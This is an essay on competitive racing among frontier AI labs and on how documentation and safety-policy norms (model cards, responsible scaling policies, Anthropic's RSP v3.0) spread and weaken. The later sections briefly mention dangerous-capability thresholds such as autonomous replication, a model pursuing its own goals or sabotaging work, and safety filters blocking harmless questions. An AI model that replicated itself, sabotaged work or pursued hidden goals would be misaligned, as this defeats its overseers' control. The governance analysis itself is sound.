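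In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan separates two causes of racing: getting ahead improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, and the lab bears only part of the danger its speed creates. The model covers the period between an AI that automates machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing labs take 18 months to cross this period, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe. The racing labs accept another month of delay only if it adds 33 times as much safety as the common rule would require.

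In Gan's model, if one lab alone slows to the common rule's pace, its two rivals cut the share of their computing power used for capability research from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. This drop is 27% of the reduction the common rule would achieve. The rivals slow because their odds of winning have changed, not because they have learned anything. If the prize were smaller, a little restraint by one lab would make the others speed up. Even the White House accord of September 2026 does not slow the race in the model, because it leaves each lab free to choose its speed.

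These numbers illustrate the argument and are not forecasts. Gan took the inputs of 18 months and a 75% risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. With a 25% risk, the gap between racing and the common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. If the risk is below about 12%, the labs don't race at the assumed speed, however strong the competition is. Median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5% to 10%, although Gan argues that the risk from a full-speed race should be higher than these general estimates.

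For influence by example, a more serious limit of Gan's model is that each lab picks one speed and keeps it, so no lab can watch another slow down and then decide to follow. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) lets two firms change speed at any time and reaches a more hopeful result. When the danger is high, only pacing can be stable. At intermediate levels of danger, both pacing and racing are stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. A visible example from one of the firms might shift those expectations.

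For one firm's delay to serve as an example to another, the other firm would have to be able to check it. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a high risk of disaster want to stop if and only if their rivals stop, and when they cannot monitor each other well, they end up in a war of attrition. This suggests that small actors, though they cannot make rivals wait, can affect even a costly practice like delay by developing and demonstrating a way to verify that rivals are waiting. That would make an agreement to delay safer to join.

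### People playing the race

Very little of this theory has been tested with human players. One of the few tests is *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), which recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. The participants played in pairs, each as a company in a technology race. In every round they chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and always paid more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won £2, but could lose everything to a setback. The chance of a setback rose with how often the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version of the game.

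Participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Both preregistered hypotheses failed. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no difference to how often participants chose Unsafe, and neither did their general appetite for risk.

The opponent's last move did predict an Unsafe choice. After an opponent chose Unsafe, the odds that a participant would do so were about 2.3 times as high as after a Safe move, controlling for the participant's own last move and position in the race. The title's claim about falling behind has weaker support. The result is barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Fernández Domingos and Han looked for both patterns only after their original hypotheses had failed, and they caution that these are associations, not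 proof of cause. In the type of analysis they had registered, even the association with the opponent's move narrowly misses significance.

Players answered Unsafe with Unsafe, but they also tended to answer Safe with Safe. If the pattern holds, a rival's good example may spread too. The experiment offers no evidence about outsiders, because both players in each pair were competing for the prize.

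### What games can say about companies

A person playing for £2 over twenty minutes is a poor stand-in for a company worth a trillion dollars. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that real races involve many actors, regulation and concern for reputation, and that the risk in their game fell only on the winner, not on the public. Results may also depend on who is playing. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) found that language models follow much more extreme strategies than people do in the same game. So we cannot use the experiment to estimate how often a developer will cut corners. At most, it shows that people can react more to a rival's conduct than to the size of the risk, even in a game that leaves out these other pressures.

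Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, recount how Boeing responded when Airbus announced the A320neo. Boeing chose to modify its 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. This was faster and cheaper, and it spared airlines costly simulator training. Larger engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software to compensate, then gave that software more authority and let it rely on a single sensor. Faulty sensor data led to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019.

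The case supports the last term of the decision rule, since fear of falling behind a rival shaped choices that affected safety. It does not support the idea that unsafe conduct spreads from one company to another, because Airbus had done nothing unsafe. Barkett and colleagues chose their cases for the quality of the records, and they say the cases show how such failures develop rather than how often they occur.

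The same research raises a problem for the decision rule, because Barkett and colleagues reject the idea that managers weigh safety against profit and knowingly choose profit. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, engineers had recorded damage to booster rocket seals on earlier flights. Each safe return made the next launch easier to approve, until those who wanted to delay had to prove that a launch was unsafe. Nobody made the calculation in the decision rule, and the people who approved the launch sincerely believed it was safe. If AI developers drift in the same way, the rule describes which way competition pushes them rather than a calculation anyone makes. A demonstration would then matter more to the employees who argue against a release than to the executives who approve it, because it gives those employees evidence they would otherwise have to produce themselves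 under a deadline.

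## Model cards as a format for others to copy

The model card is a real counterpart to the cheap document in the example above. It is a public document that describes an AI model's intended uses, test results and limits. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) set out the format and was presented at a conference in January 2019. At the time, a hospital or employer that wanted to use a trained model could rarely find out which groups of people it worked badly for. Today nearly every popular model on the main sharing site has a card, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish much longer ones for their major models. But the format began largely inside Google, and it lost some of its original content as it spread.

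### What the paper proposed

Mitchell and colleagues wanted every released model to come with a one- or two-page card divided into nine sections. They wrote a sample card for a program that detects smiles in photographs.

| Section | What the developer writes there | In the smile detector's card |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Who built the model, when, and what type it is | Researchers at Google and the University of Toronto, 2018; a neural network |
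| Intended use | Purposes, users and uses to avoid | Adding cartoon smiles to photos, for example; not for judging emotions |
| Factors | Groups and conditions that may affect results | Age and gender; skin type, camera and lighting may matter, but the data lacks them |
| Metrics | How the developer measured performance, and why | Four error rates, covering missed smiles and false alarms |
| Evaluation data | What the developer tested the model on | Part of CelebA, a public set of celebrity photos |
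| Training data | What the model learned from, or an outline if that is secret | Another part of CelebA |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and combination of groups | A reported smile was much likelier to be wrong for older men |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms and precautions | The faces belong to public figures |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns | No results by race or skin type; only two genders |

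The results by group were the most distinctive part of model cards. A model can have high overall accuracy and still fail for some people. Separate figures for women and for Black people can also miss failures for Black women. Mitchell and colleagues cite a failed 1976 lawsuit that accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges reasoned that the company hired many women and many Black people, but the women were white secretaries and the Black people were men in factory jobs.

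A few months earlier, *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) had proposed a companion document for the data that models learn from. The idea came from the datasheets supplied with electronic components. The questions cover seven topics: why the dataset was created, what it contains, how it was collected, how it was cleaned and labelled, what it is suitable for, how it will be distributed and who will maintain it. One question is whether the people in the data consented and can withdraw their consent. A model card has only a short entry on data, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest attaching a datasheet for more detail.

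### An idea from inside the industry

Eight of the model card paper's nine authors gave Google email addresses, and the ninth was at the University of Toronto. Similarly, four of the datasheet paper's seven authors listed Microsoft Research as an employer, and the other three were at Microsoft for much of the work.

So model cards are poor evidence that an outside group can change Google. They are not much better as evidence about other developers, which may have paid more attention to the idea because it came from Google researchers. The researchers also had advantages that a nonprofit would usually lack. Gebru and colleagues tested draft questions with product teams at two large American technology companies to see where the questions failed. Teams tended to avoid a section on legal and ethical considerations, so the researchers removed it and spread its questions through the other sections.

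Still, the authors were researchers and could not order their employers to publish anything. They resemble the internal supporters whom norm entrepreneurs need, and part of the practice they supported came from outside their companies. Mitchell and colleagues begin their paper with Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT who found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who later co-wrote both documentation papers, then tested three commercial programs that classify gender. The programs were almost perfect for lighter-skinned men but wrong for up to 33% of darker-skinned women. The model card made this kind of comparison a standard section, and Mitchell and colleagues thank Buolamwini by name. Her contribution is better evidence of a small actor's influence than the card itself, because she was a student when she demonstrated both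 the fault and a way to find it.

### From template to habit

The format spread first through Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. Hugging Face adopted model cards after the people behind them moved there from Google, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026). If so, the idea spread through people changing jobs, as DiMaggio and Powell's account of professions would predict. Hugging Face made the card a text file stored with the model and supplied a template, so developers no longer had to read the original model cards paper or design their own format.

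Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, counted 74,970 models on Hugging Face in October 2022. Only 32,111 (43%) had a model card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The White House obtained the first promises from leading AI companies to publish safety reports nine months later, so those promises cannot explain the early spread of model cards.

Government-led commitments are a more serious rival explanation for the largest developers. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, list three sets of commitments that Google joined: one at the White House in July 2023, a G7 code that October and another at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. All three included public reporting on what models can do and where they fall short. OpenAI had already published a "system card" for GPT-4 in March 2023, so governments did not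 invent the practice. But once the leading companies had all made similar promises, their later cards provide little evidence about the influence of example.

A system card covers a whole product, including the model and safeguards such as filters. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) credits Meta with formalising the concept, which rests on the idea that risks arise from how data, model and product work together. Meta has published 22 system cards, mostly about how Facebook and Instagram rank what users see. OpenAI and Anthropic write system cards for their frontier models, Google still calls its documents model cards, and Microsoft publishes "Transparency Notes" that serve a similar purpose. These documents have no common structure.

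### What developers kept, dropped and added

Frontier developers kept all or part of the name and the idea of publishing test results and known limits with a model, but they also added a great deal. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) begins by rating three models for dangerous capabilities. The company treats all three as "High" in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but not in the ability to improve AI itself. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) reviewed the documentation of five frontier models. It found biological risk assessments and tests by outside organisations for GPT-5, and studies of Claude 4.5's welfare and its behaviour when acting on its own.

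In 2018, the main purpose of the model card was to compare results between demographic groups. Mamirov and colleagues do not mention such results in their summary of what the five developers emphasise. They also built a scoring system for documentation, in which bias and fairness are worth only 3 points out of 100. Cyber risk is worth 5, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks together are worth another 5.

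Some of this is reasonable, since a smile detector cannot help anyone build a weapon and a chatbot has no single task for which a developer could compare error rates. But the original problem with averages remains. In its system card for *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, OpenAI estimates that 99.95% of the model's outputs will not violate the company's harassment policy. Readers cannot tell from that figure whether the remaining outputs are mostly aimed at one group.

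Developers also disclose less about training data than they used to. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, published in December 2025 for GPT-5.2, introduces the data in one sentence, as a mixture of public internet material, material from partners, and material that users, trainers and researchers provided or generated. Mitchell and colleagues accepted that developers might keep their training data secret, but asked for at least basic details of how it was distributed across groups.

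### How complete the cards are

Developers on Hugging Face have mostly filled in the parts of model cards that were easy to write. In Liang and colleagues' 2022 data, 74% of cards had a section on training, but only 17% had one on limitations and 15% had one on evaluation. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 39% had a limitations section and 47% had an evaluation section. The shares for limitations and evaluation were falling over time. These figures predate ChatGPT, so they show how the habit formed rather than current practice.

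*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) lists 43 requirements for what a model card should contain, drawn from 26 guidelines on AI ethics, three documentation frameworks, and existing cards and studies. The original model card format covers 20 of these. Five cards that earlier studies had praised covered 13 between them, and five cards of popular models covered 11. So the original format omitted more than half of the requirements, and developers left out many of the rest. The ten cards contained almost nothing on fairness, and Puhlfürß and colleagues suspect that some developers see the cards as marketing. Ten cards is a small sample, though, and half of them came from a list of good examples.

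In January 2026, Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most downloaded open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. All but two had a card, and about 75% of the cards mentioned safety. That measure is generous because it relied on a keyword search, so a vague warning that a model "may generate harmful content" could count. A model's popularity was almost unrelated to how much its developer wrote about safety in the card. If users were demanding better cards, one would expect the popular models to have them. The developer's identity mattered far more, with Meta and Google writing more about safety than Alibaba did for its Qwen models.

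Frontier developers score better, at least on completeness. Mamirov and colleagues used three language models to judge the public documentation of 50 models, drawing their criteria from the EU's AI Act and Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most providers fell below 60%. The largest gaps were in deception, hallucination and child safety. The exercise cost less than $3, so outsiders can check cheaply for missing sections. But a developer scores higher for describing a test in detail, whether or not the test was any good.

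Model cards are difficult to compare even when they contain the relevant information. Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section titles across the cards they studied, including 97 for information about usage. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, report that most frontier models now come with some documentation, but that companies often run different tests, or different versions of the same test. Mitchell and colleagues had hoped that buyers would use cards to choose between models, which these differences make harder.

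### Late and missing cards

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, though it described the model as its most capable yet. The company told Nolan and Kahn on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that documentation was "forthcoming". On 16 April, Google published the six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), in which it promised a detailed technical report once the model family was generally available, with separate reports on dangerous capabilities. According to Gülen's *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (2025), Google writes technical reports only for models it considers past the experimental stage, and reserves some safety findings for a separate audit.

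Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called the card "meager". He thought that Google had either not finished its safety tests or decided to withhold the results until the full release (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). Outsiders could not tell which, and the difference is important because unfinished tests would have been a failure in the safety work itself, not only in how Google reported it.

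A longer report appeared in late June. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). They asked the company to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable and to name the outside testers. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments and that testers including the UK's AI Security Institute had examined the model.

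OpenAI has had similar disputes. It published the card for its Deep Research tool weeks late and published none for GPT-4.1, which it said was "not a frontier model". In March 2026 it released GPT-5.4 Pro with a card that covered only GPT-5.4 Thinking. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, Mahajan and a co-author (2026) objected that probably the world's best system for some dangerous tasks had no public safety tests. They had noticed the pattern after accidentally spending $6,000 on a biology test of an earlier Pro model. Readers then pointed out that the Pro versions probably use the same model as the ordinary ones, with extra computing power to make several attempts and choose the best. Mahajan and the co-author corrected their post.

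OpenAI had given this reason before. In the GPT-5 card, it called the ordinary version's results "strong proxies" for the Pro version's, but it ran the biological tests on the Pro version too because extra computing can raise scores and the model was close to a risk threshold. So OpenAI accepted that the two versions could differ where it mattered most. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, had objected to an earlier missing card, arguing that system cards exist because the model is not all that counts.

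In each case the company defended an exception instead of rejecting the practice. Google said its model was a preview. OpenAI said one of its models was not at the frontier and another was an existing model underneath. Like the American explanations for keeping landmines in Korea, these suggest that a norm exists. They also show how a company can narrow a norm by deciding for itself what counts as a release, a frontier model or a new model.

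### Why the format spreads and thins

A basic card takes little time to write. For Liang and colleagues' study, a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and needed about 40 minutes for each. Cards may also benefit developers commercially. Weekly downloads rose by 29% for the 16 models in the second batch, while a comparison group saw no significant change. For the 26 models in the first batch, however, downloads grew no faster than in the comparison group. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday hid an effect. With so few models, the benefit remains uncertain, but a card takes so little time that a developer hardly needs a commercial reason to write one.

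A frontier system card takes far more work, especially if outsiders test the model, but a company can still choose how much of that work to do. Mitchell and colleagues deliberately let developers tailor the sections of a model card, and warned that its accuracy would depend on its author's honesty. Gebru and colleagues likewise accepted that some teams would document less to fit datasheets into their existing routines. This flexibility helped the documents spread among very different organisations, but it also let developers drop an awkward section and still call the result a model card.

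Software can fill in a section of the template without the developer thinking about its subject. Gebru and colleagues opposed automating datasheets because they wanted the questions to make people reconsider how they collected data. On Hugging Face, 85% of the few sections on environmental impact appeared to come straight from model-building tools. Better software will not help if the developer never did the work. In *MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), three language models drafted cards from papers and other documentation. The drafts agreed closely on ethical considerations, mainly because the sources contained so little about them.

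The sections that developers drop also tend to be those that could embarrass them. In November 2026 OpenAI published a card for a program that detects images of child sexual abuse, and broke down the results by age, race and sex, much as the 2018 paper had recommended. The program caught about 61% of the abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 85% to 90% for the other racial groups reported. *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) praised the company for revealing the gap and called on it to investigate the causes. Rodriguez, Matias and their colleagues, who include Margaret Mitchell, first author on the model card paper, had earlier urged makers of such programs to publish cards, though that alone is weak evidence that they influenced OpenAI. Other makers publish no cards, so nobody can tell whether their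 programs are any better. If OpenAI alone attracts criticism for a gap that its rivals may share, those rivals will have another reason not to publish.

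## Responsible scaling policies and the companies that copied them

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will test its models for severe risks and which safeguards it will apply. Unlike a model card, which describes an existing model, it deals mostly with models the company has yet to build. Like a basic model card, a framework takes little work to write, but it can commit the company to the kind of delay that no demonstration could make worthwhile in the invented figures above. A developer may therefore copy the text willingly and, years later, resist doing what it requires.

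The idea for responsible scaling policies came from ARC Evals, a small team that tested AI models for dangerous abilities. The team was part of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center until December 2023, when it became an independent nonprofit called METR. Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. By March 2025 twelve companies had such frameworks. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the best-known promise in its own.

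### How an if-then commitment works

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) describes a conditional promise. A developer names an ability that its current protections could not handle, such as helping an amateur build a biological weapon, and regularly tests its models for early signs of it. If the signs appear, the developer must put stronger protections in place before it goes further, and stop if it cannot do so in time.

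In the biological example, the developer has to keep users from getting help with weapons, by monitoring them or training the model to refuse. It also has to keep thieves from copying the model's weights, the learned numbers that would let them run the model without those restrictions. If the developer could not control users, it would have to withhold the model even from its own staff. If it could not stop thieves, it would have to secure the weights as well as possible and build no more models with such abilities until its security improved.

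METR wanted every policy to cover limits, protections, testing, the response when protections fall short, and accountability. Accountability meant that outsiders could check whether the company was following its policy, and that the company could not rewrite the policy hastily or in secret.

Anthropic organised its version around "AI Safety Levels", modelled loosely on the American government's biosafety levels for laboratories. It placed a chess program at level 1. It placed the chatbots of 2023 at level 2, because the chatbots might give instructions for a weapon but nothing more useful than a search engine would. A level 3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show some ability to act on its own. Anthropic promised to define level 4 before reaching level 3.

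METR hoped that the conditional form would appeal to people who wanted to halt AI development, because they would expect the tests to trigger a pause, and to people who thought the worry premature, because they would expect the models to pass. Both groups could sign the same document if the tests gave clear results. METR warned that the science was very new and that nobody could be sure of building such tests.

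METR also anticipated that careful developers might slow down while careless ones raced ahead. It suggested an escape clause that would let a developer continue if its rivals' progress was too dangerous and it had tried everything else, including pressing hard for regulation. The developer would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

### METR's part and Anthropic's size

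METR, then called ARC Evals, influenced Anthropic's policy even though Anthropic published first. Anthropic's policy came out on 19 September 2023, a week before METR's proposal. Anthropic's announcement credited ARC Evals with "originating and spearheading" the broader framework that had inspired its approach. Anthropic repeated the credit in the policy and named Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center. The acknowledgement is specific and early, but it was only mildly inconvenient for Anthropic because ARC Evals was not a competitor.

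METR's influence is real, but it had an unusually willing partner in Anthropic. In March 2023 Anthropic had already announced that it planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards. The two organisations also had close personal ties. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea, is married to Anthropic's president and joined the company full-time in January 2025. A nonprofit without such ties could not expect the same reception.

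METR's part was persuasion: it offered a design and expert advice. It did not lead by example, because it built no frontier models and had nothing to pause. Anthropic set the example, and it spent $433 million on computing that year, so it was small only compared with Google or OpenAI. In this case a small actor persuaded a medium-sized company, whose example larger companies may then have followed.

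Anthropic intended other companies to follow its policy. It hoped for a "race to the top", in which developers would compete to solve safety problems because solving them was the way to keep building. Anthropic's chief executive presented the policy to officials and other companies at the British government's AI summit in November 2023. The introduction to *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit* describes a race in which companies and countries would build on each other's ideas.

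### From one framework to twelve

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, days before an AI summit in Seoul. METR (2024) compared these two with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and found the same structure in all three. Each company named dangerous abilities to watch for, including help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. Each promised to test for these abilities, and to protect the weights and restrict the use of any model that came close to having them. All three also set conditions for halting development and deployment.

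OpenAI rated risks "High" or "Critical", while Google defined "Critical Capability Levels". But the structure they shared with Anthropic's policy is much more specific than the idea of testing a product before selling it, so the three companies are unlikely to have invented it independently within eight months. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026), an assessment published by the research organisation GovAI, also states that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's.

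Sixteen companies promised at Seoul to publish such policies, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published policies in its March edition and twelve again in its December edition, which showed how many of them contained each of nine elements.

| Element | Frameworks that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Restrictions on how people can use a dangerous model | 12 |
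| Some form of oversight | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| A schedule for tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

Three companies wrote frameworks without capability thresholds, which determine when an if-then commitment takes effect. Four set no conditions for halting development, the most demanding action such a commitment can require. As with model cards, the elements that every company adopted are the ones that restrict it least.

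Some traces of METR's own work survived. Magic, a small company that builds coding models, listed "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation" among the risks in its policy. This was ARC Evals' term for a model's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new obstacles, and Magic is unlikely to have arrived at the same phrase by chance. METR also offers developers sample frameworks to work from, alongside its collection *Published company policies*.

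### Whether governments would have got there anyway

Governments were asking for something similar in the same months. Anthropic acknowledged that its level 2 measures overlapped significantly with the White House commitments of July 2023. It also credited emerging proposals in Britain, the EU and the United States in its first policy. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a reply to the British government, Anthropic welcomed the government's support for such policies and wrote that "this motivated the publication" of its own. "This" could refer to the government's support or to Anthropic's wish, mentioned in the previous sentence, to see all frontier developers adopt such a policy.

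Anthropic's March 2023 announcement came before either government's initiative, which suggests that official pressure was not the main cause in its case. Some of the official interest may have started with METR. In September 2023, METR wrote that it had been consulting several parties about responsible scaling, and it cited a speech by Britain's technology secretary and a press release from a California state senator. If METR had helped persuade these politicians, it was partly responsible for the government requests, as in the boomerang pattern that Keck and Sikkink described.

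For OpenAI and Google the two explanations are harder to separate, because both published after the British summit, when government pressure and a competitor's example both favored publishing. For the nine companies that came later, the Seoul promise is the more likely trigger. All nine had signed it, and well-known developers that had not, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, had published no framework by METR's second count. This comparison is imperfect, since companies that already planned to write a framework had the least reason not to sign. Signing also didn't guarantee a framework, as six signatories had still not published one. Government pressure probably explains why most of the nine wrote a framework, and the earlier examples explain much of what they put in it.

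### What the texts commit companies to

A framework can cover all the expected topics and still leave a company free to do as it likes. To test for this, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company states the most risk it is willing to accept. A framework scores 0% on a subject it never mentions and 25% on one it covers partially, and a firm promise scores more than a statement that the company "may consider" something. One researcher scored most of the criteria and another scored those on governance, then two colleagues checked the results for consistency.

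Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI (33%), the Emirati company G42 (24%), Meta (21%) and Google DeepMind (20%). Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has yet identified, and all twelve scored below 25% on defining acceptable risk in terms an outsider could check. Most kept discretion over whether to pause.

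These scores are low partly because Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose an ambitious benchmark, drawn from industries with decades of practice. They also scored only what the frameworks promise, so a careful company with a short document would do badly, and a company could score well with a threshold set too high to catch anything. SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, as the evaluation discloses, so G42's third place warrants caution. That help is also a clear case of a nonprofit shaping a company's policy by working on it directly.

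A company that adopted the best provision from any framework for each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. For 16 of the 65 criteria, the best provision came from outside the five leading developers. Large companies could copy these provisions, but Stelling and colleagues point out that a firm with weaker models may promise more because it is less likely to have to keep its promises.

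Two companies revised their frameworks while the evaluation was under way, and both weakened some of their promises. Elon Musk's xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards and replaced "would" with "may" in several places. Its draft had contained specific capability thresholds, and its Grok 4 model, released in July 2025, exceeded those for cyberattacks. The final version, published in August, left the thresholds out. Google DeepMind replaced the names of the councils that oversee its framework with "appropriate governance function". It also allowed itself to justify releasing a model on the grounds that competitors' models already pose most of the same risk. Neither company explained its changes, so outsiders cannot tell whether the companies had learned from experience or just wanted commitments that were easier to meet.

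### Evidence that conduct changed

The best evidence of adoption in substance comes from Anthropic itself. In May 2025 it activated its level 3 safeguards, including filters that check users' requests and the model's answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) describes the work this required. Engineers had to build the filters into products, keep them cheap to run, deal with customers whose harmless questions were blocked, and persuade partners that sold the model elsewhere to use them too. The work also involved people in many departments who had other priorities. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to misuse without something very like the policy, though he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

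He judges the effect on security to be mixed, because staff disagreed about what level 3 required. Anthropic also narrowed the requirement. Anthropic (2026) records in its list of updates that on 14 May 2025, the month it activated the safeguards, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its security had to withstand, which it called a minor revision. The list also includes lapses that the company found when it reviewed its first year, among them a round of tests that finished three days late and others that omitted basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities. These lapses are small, and the fact that the company recorded them suggests it was trying to follow its policy.

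At least one other developer has declared that its models crossed a risk threshold. OpenAI rated its GPT-5.6 models "High" for biological risk, and its framework forbids releasing such a model until safeguards sufficiently reduce that risk. Anthropic says some companies also use filters similar to its own, but they could have built these for their own reasons.

### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) publicly committed the company to hold back any model that could cause a catastrophe until safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends to the whole industry, and several of the company's former promises are now only recommendations.

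| | Before version 3.0 | From version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are inadequate | Pause development and deployment | No general promise to pause |
| Security against theft by states | Required of Anthropic at higher capability levels | Recommended to the industry |
| Safeguards for future models | Set for two levels ahead | Set for the next level only |
| Automated AI research | Anthropic must show that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level | A "strong argument" for safety recommended to the industry, at a higher threshold |
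| Public reporting | No regular assessment of overall risk | A Risk Report every three to six months |
| Safety plans | No public roadmap | A Frontier Safety Roadmap of public but non-binding goals |

Anthropic kept its level 3 protections. It also promised to make a serious effort to match any competitor that had more effective safeguards, if it could do so at a similar cost.

A Risk Report goes further than a system card because Anthropic has to explain how its models could cause a catastrophe, how well its safeguards work and why it believes the benefits justify the remaining risk. The reports also cover models that only its own staff use, if these are significantly more dangerous than those already reported on. Anthropic must get outside review only when a model could automate AI research and the company has removed important information from the public version of the report.

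Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that if it paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. The same reasoning applies to the delay in the earlier table.

### Anthropic's verdict on its own example

When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, it also assessed whether the original plan had worked. It listed three successes: the policy had pushed its own staff to build stronger safeguards, the level 3 safeguards had proved feasible at a reasonable cost, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". It added that the principles behind these voluntary policies had helped inform laws in California, New York and the EU.

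Anthropic admitted two failures. It had expected that when a model crossed a threshold, it would have clear evidence of danger to persuade other companies and governments to act, but the tests left it unsure whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. The other failure was political, because governments had come to care more about competitiveness than about safety.

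Anthropic has a stake in this account, because a company that wants a say in regulation gains from having led the industry. Its phrase "a few months" understates the delay at Google, which took eight. It also leaves out the government requests that came between its policy and its rivals' frameworks. Its admissions deserve more weight because they are embarrassing, and because METR had warned in 2023 that the tests might not be good enough. But they also help Anthropic, because each failure gives it a reason to drop a promise that was about to become expensive.

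The timing of the change gives reason for suspicion. On 10 February 2026, two weeks earlier, Anthropic reported that its latest model had not reached the threshold for automating entry-level AI research, but that this was becoming harder to rule out confidently. Crossing that threshold would have required the company to make a formal case that it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. Version 3.0 removed the threshold and kept a higher one. But Anthropic published a report on that model's sabotage risk anyway, and Karnofsky says he began pushing for the new version a year before the change.

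### A broken promise or an honest correction

Critics called the change a broken promise. Many saw the willingness to stop when danger passed a set point as the whole purpose of the policy, and argued that a company has not committed to anything if it can rewrite the terms whenever they become inconvenient. Some said that Anthropic employees had repeatedly told them the policy was binding, and that people had chosen jobs partly because of it.

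Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, replies that a voluntary pause was never a core goal. He and METR wanted to make companies work harder on safeguards, test practices that regulators could later require, and build agreement about the risks. The policy had always allowed changes, and he has seen few specifics about who promised what to whom. But he concedes that the original gave too strong an impression of a unilateral commitment.

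His main argument is that promises nobody can keep distort a company's judgement. The higher levels implied security against the most capable states, which he thinks Anthropic could not achieve in time without pausing, perhaps for years. Staff therefore had a reason to conclude that a model was below the threshold, regardless of the evidence. He also doubts that a pause by Anthropic alone would alarm anyone enough to act. He expects that in the politics of 2026 it would make Anthropic look deluded and help its rivals raise money and recruit.

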